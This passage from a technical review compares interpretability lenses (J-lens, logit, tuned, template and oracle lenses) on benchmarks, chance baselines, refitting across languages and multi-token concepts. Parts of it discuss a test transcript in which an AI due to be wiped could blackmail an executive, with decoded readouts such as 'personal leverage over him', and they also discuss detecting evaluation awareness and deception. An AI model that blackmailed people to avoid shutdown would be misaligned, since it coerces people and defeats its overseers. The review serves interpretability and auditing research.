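| 62–92 | — | J-lens and logit lens converge, tuned lens stays apart |
| Last few | All similarities approach 1 | All three agree |

The J-lens has its clearest advantage in layers 38 to 58, where it begins to recover intermediate concepts and the logit lens mostly does not. Near the output, the two lenses give similar results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found the same convergence in models that read a retrieved page naming a different club from the one they were told. At the second-to-last layer, the logit lens matched the model's answer in 85.1% of cases and the J-lens in 85.6%.

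In layers 0 to 33, the logit and tuned lenses have similar vectors but quite different readouts. Nearly all of the difference in readouts comes from the tuned lens's constant b, which does not affect the cosine similarity between lens vectors.

A short calculation shows how much a constant alone can improve next-token agreement. Suppose a lens gave the same distribution Q for every input. Write P for the model's prediction in a given context and M for the average of P over all contexts. Then

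mean of KL(P, Q) = mean of KL(P, M) + KL(M, Q)

KL(P, M) depends only on the model, so the best fixed list is M itself, which mostly reflects how common each token is. Belrose and colleagues used KL(M, Q) to measure the bias of the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B and found 4 to 5 bits. A fixed list with that much bias could reduce it to zero and improve its next-token score by 4 to 5 bits just by matching the average frequencies, but it would still give no information about the state. Low bias and better next-token agreement at an early layer are therefore weak evidence that a lens has extracted any information from the state there.

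### What an unrelated word would score

Counting a hit at any layer is sensible, because researchers don't know in advance where a concept will appear. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) combines layers in the same way for this reason, noting that the intermediate entity peaks at different layers across samples and models. But the rule also gives an unrelated word many chances to succeed. If such a word has probability p of reaching the top k at one layer, and the layers are independent, its chance of a hit at one or more of 25 layers is

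1 − (1 − p)^25

Neighboring layers share most of their content, so 25 layers give fewer than 25 independent chances. The last column below treats them as five.

| Chance at one layer | 25 independent layers | 5 independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| 0.2% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 40% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 72% | 23% |

A token with a random rank in a vocabulary of 100,000 reaches the top ten 0.01% of the time, and at that rate the any-layer rule does no harm. Real words can reach high ranks far more often. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested two-step facts such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", whose intermediate concept, or bridge, is Spain. As a control, they looked up the bridge of another fact in the same category, so a question about one country had a different country as its control. In Qwen3.5-4B, the control reached the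 top 100 in 2% to 5% of cases. The top 100 made up at most 0.08% of the vocabulary, so the control reached it at least 25 times as often as a randomly ranked token would, probably because a prompt about countries raises the scores of many countries.

These rates come from one small model and a cutoff of 100, so they can't be assumed to apply to Gurnee and colleagues' benchmark. But they show that researchers have to measure the chance rate. Chance matches may especially inflate the area under the pass@k curve, because it includes large values of k, where unrelated words are more likely to make the list.

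The scoring rule probably favors the J-lens and the logit lens over the tuned lens, because they have more opportunities for chance hits. All three lenses had the same number of layers to succeed in, but the tuned lens tends to repeat the same prediction from layer to layer, which gives an unrelated word few separate chances to appear. The outputs of the other two change more with depth, and both are noisy in the first third of the model. The rule doesn't guarantee a high score, since the tuned lens still recovered almost nothing on two sets. Without a control, it is hard to say whether the rule favors the J-lens or the logit lens over the other.

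Matched unrelated tokens would provide a baseline with little extra computation. For each prompt, a researcher could use the existing readouts to score the intermediate concepts of the other prompts in the set as well. If "spider" reaches the top ten on 60% of spider prompts, and "bee" does so on 30% of them, half of that 60% may reflect a general tendency to list small animals. A second lens that scored 50% for "spider" and 5% for "bee" on the same prompts would score lower on pass@k but distinguish spiders from bees much better.

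The control words also need to be about as common as the targets. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found a correlation of 0.656 between a token's log frequency and the fixed score that GPT-2's final normalization adds to it in every readout. The study also tested a J-lens matrix with all but the largest 1% of its entries set to zero. This lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers through frequency alone. It had only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right next token, so a lens can score well by listing them every time.

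### Prompts chosen to contain the answer

Every prompt in the benchmark involves an intermediate concept, and the score ignores the other words in the lens's list. The score therefore measures how often a lens shows a concept that is present, but not how often it shows one that is absent. This false positive rate can matter more to a researcher searching unfamiliar prompts. If 50 of 1,000 prompts involve a concept, and a lens shows it on 80% of those and 10% of the other 950, the researcher gets 40 correct hits and 95 false ones, so fewer than a third are correct.

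The researcher also cannot be sure that the model used the expected intermediate step. A model might have memorized that web-spinning animals have eight legs and never represent the spider. A lens that did not show "spider" could then be correct but still be scored as a miss, so even an accurate lens could not reach a perfect score. Ni and Zou reduced this problem by keeping only facts for which the model completed each step and the combined statement correctly, which left between 3.2% and 9.2% of the facts, depending on the model. This filter shows that the model knows the intermediate fact, but not that it used that fact to reach the answer. Gurnee and colleagues test separately whether the model uses the intermediate step, by removing or exchanging the directions that each lens identifies.

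These tests use only intermediate steps that are single tokens, which favors concepts that a lens can display. We can infer little from the results about names and phrases that the vocabulary splits into several tokens, and the J-lens does much worse on those.

### How far the ranking carries over

Ni and Zou compared the J-lens with the logit lens on four open models, after choosing the layers and the scoring rule on separate prompts. Their score is the rate at which the bridge reaches the top 100, minus the rate for the control, averaged over the chosen layers. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, when the model answered alone, the two lenses scored almost the same, with 0.82 for the J-lens and 0.78 for the logit lens.

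The J-lens scored higher than the logit lens, 0.24 against 0.05, when the other speakers in the transcript unanimously gave a wrong answer and the model went along with them. The gap was much wider in Qwen3.5-4B, at 0.85 against 0.06, but the J-lens scored only 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Llama and Qwen3.6-27B, Ni and Zou had selected layers where the J-lens was ahead on their development prompts, so the comparison on those two models tests only whether that lead persists.

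The results also depend on the cutoff of 100. With a cutoff of 10, the J-lens score on the same cases falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three models. With a cutoff of 500, the gap between the lenses in Gemma shrinks from 0.19 to 0.07. When Ni and Zou dropped the cutoff and compared the ranks of the bridge and the control directly, the J-lens still scored higher than the logit lens in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, but no longer did in Qwen3.6-27B, and scored slightly lower in Gemma. The logit lens had also ranked the bridge above the control, but mostly outside the top 100. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) similarly reports that two ways of scoring a concept's rank under the J-lens put its peak about fifteen layers apart.

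Results had already varied between models for DoLa, a method built on the logit lens that aims to make answers more factual. DoLa uses the lens to get token probabilities from an earlier layer, then favors the tokens whose probability has risen most by the final layer. Its developers had reported results only for the Llama 1 family. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten models from seven families, choosing the best settings for each. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for Llama 1 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. It stayed the same for five models and fell for three, including a drop from 44% to 39% for Qwen 2 72B.

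Da Silva and colleagues trace the failures to DoLa's assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. In their logit-lens readouts, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both stayed low until the same layer and then rose together, so comparing the final layer with an early one did little to separate them. The failures are therefore partly due to DoLa itself and are not evidence that the lens readouts were inaccurate, but they show the risk of assuming that a pattern found with a lens in one family of models holds in another.

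## What changes when a lens is averaged over different texts and positions

Researchers can test how much a readout depends on the averaging by refitting the lens on different texts or positions and comparing the two readouts. If the model and the stored state stay the same, any difference must come from the lens. The J-lens's benchmark scores changed little when Gurnee and colleagues refitted it on varying amounts of similar text, but its top token often changed when other researchers refitted it in different languages.

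### How many texts the average needs

Gurnee and colleagues built J-lenses from between 1 and 1,000 texts, each 128 tokens long. On Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens built from 10 texts beat the logit and tuned lenses, and using more texts improved it modestly. Nanda interprets these results to mean that 10 texts work almost as well as 1,000, and that even one gives a respectable lens. Needing so few texts makes the method practical for very large models. Nanda and two collaborators fitted a J-lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on four texts in about an hour, using eight H200 GPUs.

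Averaging over even one text covers many uses of the model's states, because a text of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of a source position and a target position at or after it. These pairs are far from independent, since they all come from one passage. Across independent texts, the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so going from 10 texts to 1,000 cuts it about tenfold. If the added texts improve the score only modestly, random error was probably not the main factor limiting it.

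*How to track your tangent space* (2026) tests lenses without averaging. For Qwen, OLMo and LLaMA models, it replaces the averaged matrix with the exact Jacobian at each state. This Jacobian depends on the surrounding text as well as the model's weights, and the paper suggests that the contextual information adds noise and probably makes these local lenses perform worse.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines which directions remain after averaging. Its experiments use sequences with three independent hidden variables, generated by a hidden Markov model, a process in which unseen states produce the visible symbols. The experiments varied the strength of each variable's effect, its consistency over distance, or its consistency across contexts. The lens's main directions matched the hidden variables, and their order followed whichever property the experiment varied. Averaging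 over more texts therefore does little to bring out a direction whose effect changes with the context.

### Changes to the recipe

Gurnee and colleagues also tested five ways of computing the Jacobian for each text, and tried both a mean and a median for combining the Jacobians across texts. They scored each version on how well it recovered known intermediate concepts and on how much the model's output changed when they removed the concept's lens vector from the state.

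| Choice | Default | Alternative | Result on Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Second-to-last | Last | The default, with a mean, recovered slightly more concepts |
| Attention | A change in the state can alter where later positions attend | Attention patterns stay fixed | Fixed patterns could increase the effect of removing a lens vector |
| Combining texts | Mean | Median | Fairly similar |
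| Positions included | All | Leave out the first few tokens, or positions followed by punctuation or symbols | No meaningful improvement |

The attention variant separates two ways a state can affect later positions. In attention, queries and keys determine how much a position attends to each earlier one, and values determine what it copies from them. A change to the state of "spider" can make a later position attend to it more, or it can change what that position copies. Fixing the attention patterns leaves only the copying. Doing this could strengthen the effect of removing a lens vector, which suggests that the copied content matters more than the attention patterns for the model's later output.

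Gurnee and colleagues also compared a lens that uses only a state's effect on its own position with one that uses only its effects on later positions. According to Nanda, the same-position version only mildly outperforms the logit lens, so most of the J-lens's advantage comes from including effects on later positions. This fits the "Michael Jordan" example.

Nanda adds the caveat that many intermediate concepts are probably still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well, and that the benchmark doesn't score a lens higher for showing them in earlier layers. The J-lens's developers did find the same-position version better than the logit lens at earlier layers, which could matter a good deal to someone trying to find when a concept first appears.

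Yan and colleagues, however, describe the lens as having a short horizon. They measured the strength of the connection between two positions by the squared size of its Jacobian. A pair with a Jacobian three times as large as another's therefore counts nine times as much, and a few strong connections between nearby tokens can dominate the measure. The J-lens may thus owe its advantage more to the next few tokens than to the rest of the passage.

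None of these variations changes the kind of text very much. Gurnee and colleagues drew their default sample from a broad mixture similar to training data. They found no meaningful improvement when they restricted that mixture, but a readout can change even if its benchmark score doesn't improve.

### Fitting the same lens in two languages

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change to the texts. For both Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, they fitted one J-lens on 100 texts from English web pages and another on 100 from Chinese ones. They then applied both lenses to the same stored states, taken from the final position of each of 80 prompts at four layers, and checked whether the lenses ranked the same token first.

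On Ministral, they also measured how much the readout changes when only the sample of texts changes. For both English and Chinese, they fitted two lenses on non-overlapping sets of texts and compared them. The table gives the share of prompts on which the two lenses' top tokens differed.

| Lenses compared on Ministral-3-8B | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
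| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

At layer 22, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on all 80 prompts, while two lenses in the same language differed on at most eight, so random variation between samples can't explain the gap between languages. The gap narrows closer to the output, as expected, because the J-lens approaches the logit lens there and the fitting texts matter less. At layer 31, a few layers from the end, the English and Chinese lenses still differed on nearly two thirds of prompts.

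He and colleagues tested more combinations on Qwen3.5-9B, including German, for which they used 90 prompts and left out words that look alike in English and German. They also fitted a ridge lens, which is related to the tuned lens and uses regression with a penalty on large weights.

| Lenses compared on Qwen3.5-9B | Texts per lens | Layer 21 | Layer 24 | Layer 26 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
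| English and Chinese J-lens | 100 | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| English and Chinese J-lens | 300 | 79% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
| English and German J-lens | 100 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| English and German J-lens | 300 | 87% | 78% | 51% | 27% |
| English and Chinese ridge lens | 100 | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| English J-lens and English ridge lens | 100 | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |

Tripling the number of texts made almost no difference, so a lack of data doesn't explain the disagreement. The disagreement doesn't depend on a change of script either, since it also appears with German. The last row compares two types of lens fitted on the same English texts, and they differ about as often as the English and Chinese J-lenses do. On this model, the choice of texts can matter as much as the choice of method. However, He and colleagues fitted only one lens per language and sample size on Qwen, so the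 baseline for same-language refits comes only from Ministral.

In one example, a Chinese prompt gives the capital of China and asks for the capital of the UK. For the same state at layer 26 of Qwen, the J-lens fitted on English ranks "London" first, and the one fitted on Chinese ranks "伦敦" (London) first.

Averaging can produce this result even if the state carries the idea of London in a language-neutral form. Suppose strengthening the idea raises the score of "London" by 1 in English texts and the score of "伦敦" by 1 in Chinese texts. An average over English texts then gives 1 for "London" and 0 for "伦敦", and an average over Chinese texts gives the reverse. If 90% of the texts were English and 10% Chinese, the averages would be 0.9 and 0.1, and "London" would come first even on a Chinese prompt.

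The language a whole readout appears to be in can change in the same way. For each prompt, He and colleagues recorded the most common script among the top tokens at the four layers. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, that script was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. They saw this difference less often with 300 texts per lens, and never on control prompts whose answers were digits or proper nouns with the same expected token in both languages.

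### Splitting a token's score into shared features

Counting different top tokens overstates the disagreement when the tokens are translations of each other. "London" and "伦敦" count as different, just as "London" and "banana" do. Sparse Readout Prism, which He and colleagues developed to tell such cases apart, splits each token's score into parts that several tokens can share.

The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix, instead of on the model's states as is usual. It writes the row for each token v as

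w_v = mean row + sum over features i of z_i d_i + residual

where d_i is the direction of a feature, z_i is the amount of that feature in the row, and at most 128 or 256 of the amounts are nonzero. A lens scores a token by taking the inner product of its row with the transported state, so the score splits in the same way. Feature i contributes

z_i × (transported state · d_i)

and these contributions, together with the parts from the mean row and the residual, add up exactly to the original score. The method leaves the lens itself unchanged.

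Suppose the row for "London" contains 3 units of a London feature and 1 unit of an English-word feature, while the row for "伦敦" contains 3 units of the London feature and 1 unit of a Chinese-word feature. If one lens produces a transported state whose inner products with the London, English and Chinese features are 4, 1 and 0, the two tokens score 13 and 12. If another lens gives 4, 0 and 1, they score 12 and 13. The top token changes, but the London feature contributes 12 points to its score under both lenses. He et al. call the feature with the largest contribution, positive or negative, the dominant feature.

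The reconstruction is good but not exact. He and colleagues tested it on differences between two tokens' scores. They counted a success when it scored the correct token higher and its error was less than half the true difference. It succeeded in 72% to 81% of cases across six models, 9 to 17 percentage points more than the best simpler method. It was least reliable when the two scores were close, succeeding for 23% of the closest pairs and 97% of the most widely separated.

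The method can also distinguish meanings that share a token. On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens for Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 points above "insect". The features that contribute most to this difference concern software defects. In a sentence about a small crawling animal, insect features contribute more to the score for "bug". The token's score alone doesn't distinguish the two meanings, because both share one row of the unembedding matrix.

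He and colleagues tested this on CoarseWSD-20, a collection of sentences in which people have labeled the meaning of an ambiguous word. They chose eight features for each meaning, using only the training sentences. They then assigned each new sentence to the meaning whose eight features contributed most to the word's score.

| Basis for the prediction | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
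|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per meaning | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Eight features, chosen with shuffled labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All features | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| The full state before decoding | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

The features retain most of the full state's information about meaning. But they were chosen using labeled sentences, so the result does not show that a researcher could identify the meaning from a single unfamiliar readout without such labels.

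### Different tokens with a shared feature

On Qwen at layer 26, the English and Chinese J-lenses gave different top tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same dominant feature on 75%. This means they shared a dominant feature on at least about half of the prompts where their top tokens differed, including one where the tokens were "London" and "伦敦".

Translation explains less of the difference between top tokens earlier in the model. At layer 21, the top tokens differed on 80% of prompts and the dominant feature matched on 26%, so at most a third of the prompts with different top tokens could have had the same dominant feature. Over all four layers, the dominant feature matched in 44% of the cases with different top tokens on Qwen, and in 60% to 61% on Ministral. In the remaining cases, the lenses may have pointed to different concepts, or to the same concept that the method had split into different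 features.

A shared feature could also be trivial, such as one that many common words share. He and colleagues checked for this by comparing the full lists of feature contributions with cosine similarity. The similarity between English and Chinese lenses averaged about 0.70 on both models. It stayed above 0.50 after they removed the dominant features, and was below 0.10 when they paired different concepts from the same type of task. A generic feature would have raised the similarity between different concepts too. Two Ministral lenses fitted on texts in the same language scored 0.98 to 0.99, so the language of the texts still changes how much each feature contributes.

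The features depend on how the autoencoder was trained. He et al. trained three dictionaries on Qwen3.5-2B from different random starting points. For pairs of contrasting tokens such as "bug" and "insect", a third dictionary recovered 72% to 75% of the related tokens that the other two agreed on. A feature in one dictionary could be spread over several in another. "The same dominant feature" therefore applies only within one dictionary, and a different dictionary might give a different rate of agreement. The dictionary also comes entirely from the model's output matrix. Agreement between two lenses shows that they lead to related words, but not that the model uses the corresponding concept to compute its answer.

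### Whether models "think in English"

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues used the logit lens to study which language Llama 2 models work in when the prompt is not in English. In the middle layers, the English version of the answer often scored higher than the version in the prompt's language, which took the lead only near the final layer. They concluded that the models' concepts lie closer to English than to other languages.

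Gurnee and colleagues reported a similar result with the J-lens on Sonnet 4.5. They asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the model answered 大 ("big"). The middle-layer readouts contained the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. They also contained the word "Chinese", which may represent the language required for the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model "in some sense" thinks in English.

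The refitting results weaken this argument where it depends on which words appear in the readout. A J-lens averaged over mostly English text can rank "big" above 大 even if the state carries a concept of size that belongs to neither language. The 2024 result does not have this problem because the logit lens is not fitted to any texts, but that lens uses the model's output matrix, which may itself favor English.

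Nanda points to one way this could happen. If English tokens have longer rows in the output matrix, perhaps because they are more common, their scores will vary more from state to state, which makes them more likely to reach the top of a ranked list. Suppose scores follow a bell curve centered on zero, and a typical token must score four standard deviations above the mean to make the list. A token whose row is 20% longer has scores that are 20% more spread out, so it would reach that score about 13 times as often.

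He and colleagues applied the logit lens to Qwen3.5-2B on the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, "It was the best of times, it was". At the second "it", the top token at layer 18 was 最差, Chinese for "worst", which comes later in the sentence. If English tokens on a Chinese prompt are evidence that a model thinks in English, this token would be evidence that Qwen thinks in Chinese on an English prompt. Many of the neighboring readouts are meaningless fragments, so one token is weak evidence for either conclusion.

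Gurnee and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the ranking. They used a lens-coordinate swap, which exchanges how strongly a state points along two lens vectors and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Exchanging "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the model's Chinese answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). Directions labeled with English words affected an answer in Chinese, which is good evidence that the two languages share part of the computation.

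But the swap can't show that the shared part is English. If a and b are the state's coordinates on the lens vectors for "big" and "long", the swap changes the state by

(a − b) × (vector for "long" − vector for "big")

Suppose each lens vector is the sum of a concept vector and a language vector, so that "big" is the concept of bigness plus an English component. Nanda expects roughly this structure, with translations of a word pointing in similar directions and differing mainly by a language vector. Subtracting "big" from "long" would then cancel the English component they share. The swap would move the state from bigness to length without changing its language, which would also explain why the answer came out in Chinese. Swapping the Chinese words would move the state in the same direction.

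A more informative test would compare two swaps of equal strength, one using the vectors for "big" and "long" from a lens fitted on English and the other using those for 大 and 长 from a lens fitted on Chinese. If both worked equally well, the English label would be a product of the lens. If the English swap worked better at the middle layers, that would be evidence that the model favors English there.

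Nanda and two collaborators ran part of this comparison on Qwen 3.6 27B. They used the Chinese token for the intermediate concept as one of their baselines and report that the multilingual results replicated for both reading and swapping. But they fitted their lens on 25 texts, mostly from the Pile, which is largely English. The lens therefore probably gives better vectors for English words than for Chinese ones, which puts the Chinese baseline at a disadvantage. Nanda still thinks the overall evidence suggests that Claude represents concepts in English by default, but suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

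### Why benchmark scores can stay the same while the top token changes

The stable benchmark scores and the changing top tokens are compatible, partly because adding texts and changing their language have different effects. Adding texts of the same kind reduces random error, which was already small. On Ministral, two lenses fitted on separate sets of 100 English texts gave the same top token on at least 92% of prompts. Changing the language changes the quantity being estimated, so adding more English texts will not make their average match an average over Chinese texts.

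The measures also differ in how sensitive they are to change. If refitting moved a concept from first place to second on every prompt, and the benchmark counted ranks up to 100, the score would fall only from 1 to 0.85, while the rate of agreement on the top token would fall from 100% to zero. A researcher who reads the first few tokens for a general theme might not notice the difference, but one who relies on the top token alone could reach a different conclusion.

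The same dependence could affect readouts within one language. A lens fitted on texts that often discuss tests and supervision might rank words such as "test" or "monitored" higher than a lens fitted on recipes would, even when both read the same state. He et al. propose measuring this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They would keep the language and task fixed, vary how often the fitting texts mention oversight, and compare how much each feature contributes to the model's choice between two actions, using identical states. A separate test that adds and removes signs of oversight in the prompt would show whether those contributions also track the model's actual choices.

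## What changes when the vocabulary changes

Refitting a lens on different texts can reorder its list, but the list still contains only tokens, so a concept has its own lens vector only if its name is a single token. Tokenizers give common strings their own tokens and split rarer ones, and a string's frequency can be a poor guide to whether a model uses the concept it names. In Nanda's example, many models split numbers into single digits, but a model that computes 22 as an intermediate result probably still has a direction for it.

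### Concepts without their own token

When a name spans several tokens, a readout may show only the first piece. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' test transcripts, an AI system that is due to be wiped could blackmail an executive. The J-lens's top entries there were "black" and "ext". On a question whose intermediate concept was photosynthesis, its closest entry was "phot".

A fragment such as "black" is ambiguous because it could also be the start of "black hole" or "black coffee". Combining the pieces doesn't solve the problem. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out that adding or averaging token vectors gives the same result for "black hole" and "hole black". Gurnee and colleagues found that averaging J-lens scores over a word's tokens did not help either.

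Other concepts have no short name. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that some abstract concepts slightly raise the scores of many tokens, so that none stands out, even if the model represents each concept as a single direction.

A list of single words also leaves out how the words relate, and adding more single words to the vocabulary cannot fix this. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe one spider with eight legs or eight spiders with an unknown number of legs. In an audit, a researcher who saw "user", "model" and "deceive" could not tell from those words who is deceiving whom.

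A model may represent a concept as a single unit even when the tokenizer splits its name. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that language models internally combine the pieces of a word into one representation, from which they can recover the original pieces. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* tested something similar on five open models. It split 500 words that are normally single tokens into two pieces each, such as "air" and "port", and derived a vector from the model's states after it had read both pieces. That vector was closest to the J-lens vector of the correct word in at least 98% of cases. The first piece's vector, or the average of both pieces' vectors, succeeded in at most 66.8%.

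This is good evidence that the models reassemble split words. However, these words were single tokens throughout training, so we would expect the models to have developed a direction for each one. The test can't show whether they also reassemble a phrase like "prompt injection", which was always split into several tokens during training.

### A template for each word

Extending the J-lens to longer names is difficult because a model says them one token at a time. The chance of saying "photosynthesis" depends on having already said "phot", so a researcher would have to sample the first pieces before computing the derivative. Gurnee and colleagues' template lens avoids derivatives and instead collects states from just before the model would say the word:

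1. Choose a vocabulary in advance. Theirs had about 12,700 common words.
2. For each word, ask Claude to write short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it. The passages vary in topic and style and never contain the word.
3. Run the model on the passages and average its states at the final position. This average is μ_w for the word w.
4. Subtract μ, the mean over all words, to remove what the passages have in common.
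5. Multiply by the inverse of the states' covariance matrix Σ. This step, called whitening, gives less weight to directions that vary a lot from passage to passage.

The resulting vector, or template, is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where the small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. For example, suppose the "photosynthesis" passages shift the average state by 2 along one direction, which has a variance of 16, and by 1 along another, which has a variance of 1. If the two directions vary independently, the template's entries are about 2/16 = 0.125 and 1/1 = 1. The smaller shift counts for more because it is more unusual.

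Researchers can use templates to read and swap concepts, as they do with J-lens vectors. The two would roughly coincide under the conditions of Stein's lemma, but in practice they can differ a lot. *Template lens* (ec75hash, 2026) refitted the method on Qwen3.6-27B with 12 words. For the five words that are single tokens in that model, the median cosine similarity between the template and the J-lens vector was 0.115. This is well above chance in a space of 5,120 dimensions, but the vectors still point in quite different directions. One of the five words was "blackmail", so a J-lens on Qwen could show the whole word, which appeared only as "black" on Claude.

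Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens and the template lens on 126 multihop prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The J-lens reliably ranked single-token concepts in its top ten but did much worse as the concepts got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. The researchers found the same pattern when they swapped the concepts in 112 pairs, 59 of them multi-token, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. For example, the model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven templates changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors of "tch" and "beeth" did not.

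On single-token concepts, the template lens was slightly worse at readouts and modestly better at swaps. Both differences reversed on the original benchmark of 50 single-token concepts, so neither lens is clearly better when both have a vector for the concept.

The refit by ec75hash shows a similar decline with length, using held-out passages that lead up to each word:

| Tokens in the word | Template lens ranks the word first of 12 | J-lens ranks its first token in the top ten of 248,320 |
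|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 92% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% |
| 4 | 92% | 0% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because random guessing would succeed 8% of the time with 12 words and 0.004% with the full vocabulary. The J-lens's decline is more informative because its list is the same size in every row. But only two of the words, "Tchaikovsky" and "eavesdropping", had four tokens, so the decline may partly reflect which words ec75hash chose. Predicting the next word at a late layer, as the test requires, is also easier than finding an unstated intermediate concept.

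In a second test, ec75hash used 175 words, many of them about deception and honesty. The template lens ranked the correct word first on only 31% of held-out passages and in the top ten on 52%. A longer vocabulary covers more concepts, but it also gives each word more near-synonyms that can outrank it.

### What goes wrong with templates

The template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the answer too early, because both learn from states that tend to come before a word. Gurnee and colleagues also found that a few words appeared near the top of many readouts where they seemed irrelevant. They removed these words from the vocabulary, which worked, but they acknowledge that it is not a principled solution. The lens also can no longer show those words when they are relevant.

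The final layer provides a clear test for a lens, because the state there determines what the model outputs next. On transcripts where the next word was in the template vocabulary, the template lens ranked it in the top ten only 67% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues report that J-lens readouts predict the next token more reliably at that layer.

Some templates fail because their passages don't lead the model to predict the intended word. In the 175-word vocabulary, ec75hash found 13 weak templates, including those for "scheming" and "infiltrate". Another model had written the passages, and Qwen rarely ranked the intended word among its 50 most likely continuations. The template for "bluff" also responded to "cliff", which is another meaning of "bluff". A researcher looking for deception could therefore find "scheming" on the word list and wrongly assume that the lens would detect it.

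### Reading whole phrases

A vocabulary of 12,700 words allows about 26 quadrillion four-word sequences, too many to list in advance. Gurnee and colleagues built the oracle lens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to read phrases without a fixed list. The lens relies on two additional trained models.

Researchers used templates to train a reconstructor, a model that converts any phrase into an estimated template vector. They then froze the reconstructor and used reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, which takes a state and generates phrases. The oracle receives a higher reward when a weighted sum of the phrases' vectors, with no negative coefficients, reproduces more of the state. To read a new state, researchers sample phrases from the oracle, convert them to vectors, and fit the coefficients.

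The trained oracle explained an average of 31% of the variance, after whitening, at positions in the assistant's turns of held-out transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this figure may be low because the lens recovers only the concepts in the model's workspace. But the oracle could also be missing phrases that would fit. *Oracle Lens*, a public version for Qwen3.6-27B, explains about 18% with eight phrases, while the example phrases used in its training explain 48%. Doubling its training examples from 100,000 to 200,000 did not improve it.

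The phrases can show relationships that separate words leave out. On the blackmail transcript, the oracle produced "personal leverage over him" and "expose his affair and" at an ordinary word in an email's sign-off. On a program with a bug, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the mistake.

At most positions the phrases resemble the text that comes next, but at punctuation and other boundaries they sometimes read like comments on the situation. In an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, the oracle produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the timestamp. When Gurnee and colleagues sampled the model's continuations from that position, they got only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago", so the phrase was not simply a prediction of the next few words.

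### How a decoder can invent content

The oracle is a language model, so it can write a plausible phrase that the state does not support. Gurnee and colleagues expect it to invent less than natural language autoencoders do, because its reconstructor is frozen. Natural language autoencoders train the reconstructor together with the model that writes the text, so the reconstructor can adapt to invented details and learn to use them as a code.

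Some words in a phrase may be inaccurate, since the reward depends on how well the phrases fit as a group. "Expose his affair and" might improve the fit mostly because it contains "affair". A researcher could test this by replacing "expose" with "forgive", converting the new phrase to a vector and checking whether the fit gets worse.

A decoder's output may also include inferences that the first model didn't make. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list hallucination and vagueness as problems with a related family of decoders. They also warn that text inversion, where a decoder recovers the original text from a state, makes these decoders hard to evaluate. A decoder that can do this can infer from the recovered text that an email describes blackmail, whether or not the first model did.

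*What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) gives an example of partly invented content, in which a free-text decoder usually got the sign of a number right but made up the amount. The study showed Qwen3.6-27B a program that prints an order total of −53.52 because of a negative quantity. The decoder then read a single state from the end of the file ten times. Six readings gave a negative total with the wrong amount, such as −5 or −12.5, and another gave a positive total of $52.

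*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reduces this risk by separating the proposal of a phrase from its scoring. Its method, Concept Lens, takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens as possible first pieces and has the model complete them with the original prompt in view. To score each candidate, the researchers ask the model to keep the concept in mind, then give it the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris". They derive a vector from the model's states during that sentence and compare it with the original state. The model can still guess candidates from the prompt, but the score doesn't depend on how likely it was to propose them.

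Across five open models and 2,400 prompts, Concept Lens ranked the intended concept in its top ten an average of 36.6% of the time when it started from the J-lens, and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, the variant with a modified backward pass. A template lens rebuilt for the same models did so 21.7% of the time. Replacing the state with one from a paired prompt, while keeping the candidates fixed, shifted the ranking toward the paired prompt's concept, so the scores depend on the state as well as the candidates.

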